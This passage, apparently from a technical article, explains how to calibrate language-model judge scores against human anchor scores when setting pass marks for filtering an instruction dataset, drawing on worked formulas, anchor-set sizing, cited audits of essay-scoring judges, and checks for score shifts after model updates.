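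Suppose a judge's scores for the anchor set average 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and people's average 3.9 with a standard deviation of 0.8. The judge is too generous and uses half as much of the scale. The correction is

$$x' = 3.9 + \frac{0.8}{0.4}\,(x - 4.5) = 2x - 5.1$$

A judge's 5 becomes 4.9, and its 4 becomes 2.9. To find the judge score that corresponds to a human pass mark of 4.0, turn the formula round:

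$$x = 4.5 + \frac{0.4}{0.8}\,(4.0 - 3.9) = 4.55$$

If both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve, people would pass about 45% of the instructions. The judge would pass about 89% with an uncorrected pass mark of 4.0, and 45% with a corrected one of 4.55.

An offset alone would give almost the same pass mark, 4.6, because 4.0 is close to the human average. The two corrections differ more for pass marks further from that average. For a human pass mark of 4.5, the linear correction gives 4.8, while the offset gives 5.1, which no instruction can reach.

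The judge's scores also have to be fine-grained enough for the new pass mark. An average of five whole-number scores moves in steps of 0.2, so a pass mark of 4.55 is in practice 4.6. If the judge gives a single whole number, only a 5 passes, and no correction can separate one 5 from another. Averaging repeated calls at a temperature above zero would help, because an instruction that scores 4 on some calls and 5 on others would get an average in between.

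### How large the anchor set should be

The average difference between people's and the judge's scores is only an estimate. If their correlation in this example is 0.5, the differences for individual items have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.4^2 - 2 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.4} \approx 0.69$$

The 95% margin of error for the offset is then about 0.25 with 30 items and 0.14 with 100. With 30 items, the right pass mark could be anywhere from about 4.35 to 4.85, which is a wide range for a judge whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.4.

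Experiments support similar advice. In Sunkavalli's audit, an offset reduced the judges' typical error from 191 points to 167 with 10 essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100, so the first 10 essays gave most of the improvement. Mukherjee and colleagues found linear rescaling unreliable with fewer than about 40 items. Züfle and colleagues found that 32 randomly chosen conversations brought the judges' score distributions much closer to the human one than 8 did, and that 128 brought them slightly closer still. They got nearly the full benefit from 8 conversations when they chose a set that had worked well for other judges.

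Corrections that can bend the scale, rather than only shift and stretch it, need more data. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares a linear correction with a neural network that reshapes the whole distribution. The linear correction gave a better distribution with 100 human-scored items. The network was better on every measure with 1,500, but that is more than most dataset makers will want to score by hand just to set a pass mark.

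### Why the ranking stays the same

A linear correction has the form $x' = a + bx$, and $b$ is positive because it is a ratio of standard deviations. For any two items,

$$x'_1 - x'_2 = b\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

After the correction, the item the judge scored higher still has the higher score, and the correlation with people's scores stays the same.

*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) tested 17 corrections on five datasets with five-point scales. Fourteen of the corrections significantly reduced the error. The median rank correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after correction, even though some of the methods could have reordered items.

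The linear correction above ignores which human score belongs to which item. It needs only two averages and two standard deviations, so even a judge that scored at random would end up with the same average and spread as the human scores. For example, when Züfle and colleagues applied their correction to a second set of conversations, between callers and booking agents, the judges' scores became far more similar to one another. But when asked to pick the more successful of two conversations, most judges did no better than a rule that always picks the shorter one. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compares judges with workers' ratings, calibration reduced the average bias to 0.003 or less, but giving every item the same score removed the bias about as well. After calibration, the best judge still explained only 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings.

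For this reason, anyone reporting a calibrated judge should also report how well its scores correlate with people's. In the worked example, the corrected pass mark keeps the right number of instructions, but with a correlation of 0.5, people would have passed only about 63% of them, compared with 45% of instructions picked at random.

Separate corrections for different groups of items are an exception, because they can change the ranking between groups. If a judge scores Portuguese queries half a point too low and English ones correctly, adding half a point to the Portuguese scores correctly moves some of those queries past English ones. But each group then needs its own anchor set. At 30 queries per language, the 29 languages in ITC would need 870, and some languages don't have 30. Separate corrections for each dimension can also change the ranking by average score.

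### What calibration repaired in the audit

Sunkavalli tested three corrections on essays not used to fit them. The errors below are averages over the judges. The last two columns are for Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the strictest judges, and use a pass mark of 600 points.

| Correction, fitted on 100 essays | Typical error | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
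| Offset | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile | 178 | 14% | 14% |

An equipercentile correction replaces each judge score with the human score at the same percentile rank. For example, it replaces the judge's top 10% of scores with the top 10% of human scores.

Before correction, Nova Lite wrongly failed more than half of all the essays. After correction, it still misjudged 26%, wrongly failing 10% and wrongly passing 16%. Sunkavalli concludes that none of these judges should decide on its own who passes an exam. In a filter for instructions with the same error rates, wrongly failing 10% is tolerable if lost instructions are easy to replace, but the 16% wrongly passed would end up in the dataset.

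Giving every essay the average human score would have produced an error of about 180 points, the standard deviation of the human scores. The uncorrected judges did worse than this baseline, and the best correction beat it by only about 26 points.

Sunkavalli attributes the poor result of the equipercentile correction to overfitting. A simpler explanation is that this correction gives the judge's scores the same spread as the human scores. At the judges' average correlation of 0.515, the earlier formula for a judge's squared error gives a typical error of about 177 points with that spread and 154 with the spread that minimizes the error. The linear correction's error matches the second figure, so that correction seems to have worked like a regression, with the slope $s_H/s_J$ multiplied by the correlation.

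In the example with averages of 4.5 and 3.9, a regression with a correlation of 0.5 has a slope of 1 and puts the pass mark at 4.6, compared with 4.55 from matching the spread. Matching the spread keeps as many instructions as people would keep, while regression gives the best guess of the human score for each instruction. Dataset makers who publish the scores should say which method they used.

### Rechecking after a model change

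A correction applies to one version of one model. Five of the comparisons in Sunkavalli's audit are between an older and a newer model from the same company, on the same Portuguese essays:

| Change of model | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

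All five shifts were larger than chance would produce. They went in different directions, even within the Sonnet line, so nobody could have predicted the next one from the last. On a scale from 1 to 5, a shift of 133 points in 1,000 would be about half a point. If a judge changed that much partway through scoring a dataset, the remaining queries would face a much stricter filter than the earlier ones.

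Users can't always choose when to switch models, because companies can change the model behind a name and withdraw old models. Sonnet 4 became unavailable to Sunkavalli between the Portuguese and the English essays, so it gave no English scores. Dataset makers can avoid this problem by running an open model on their own computers.

Agreement with people, measured by weighted kappa, changed along with severity in four of the five cases, though Sunkavalli had expected updates to change only severity. Tracking agreement alone could therefore have revealed most of these updates, but it is less sensitive than comparing averages and doesn't show which way the scores moved or by how much.

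The recheck compares the old and new versions' scores for the same items, so it needs no new human scores. With 20 essays, it detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. The 19-point shift needed about 100. As a rough rule, an 80% chance of detecting a shift of $\Delta$ takes

$$n \approx \frac{8\,s_d^2}{\Delta^2}$$

items, where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences between the two versions' scores. If that is 0.5 on a five-point scale, about 50 items are enough to detect a shift of 0.2, and a shift of 0.1 takes about 200.

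If the scores have moved, the dataset maker can fit a new correction using the human scores already in the anchor set. In a simulation of the 133-point change, fitting a correction for each version on 100 essays reduced the false drop to 0.1 points on average, and to within 13 points of zero in 95% of cases. A new version can also rank the items differently while keeping the same average, so it's worth recalculating its correlation with the human scores.
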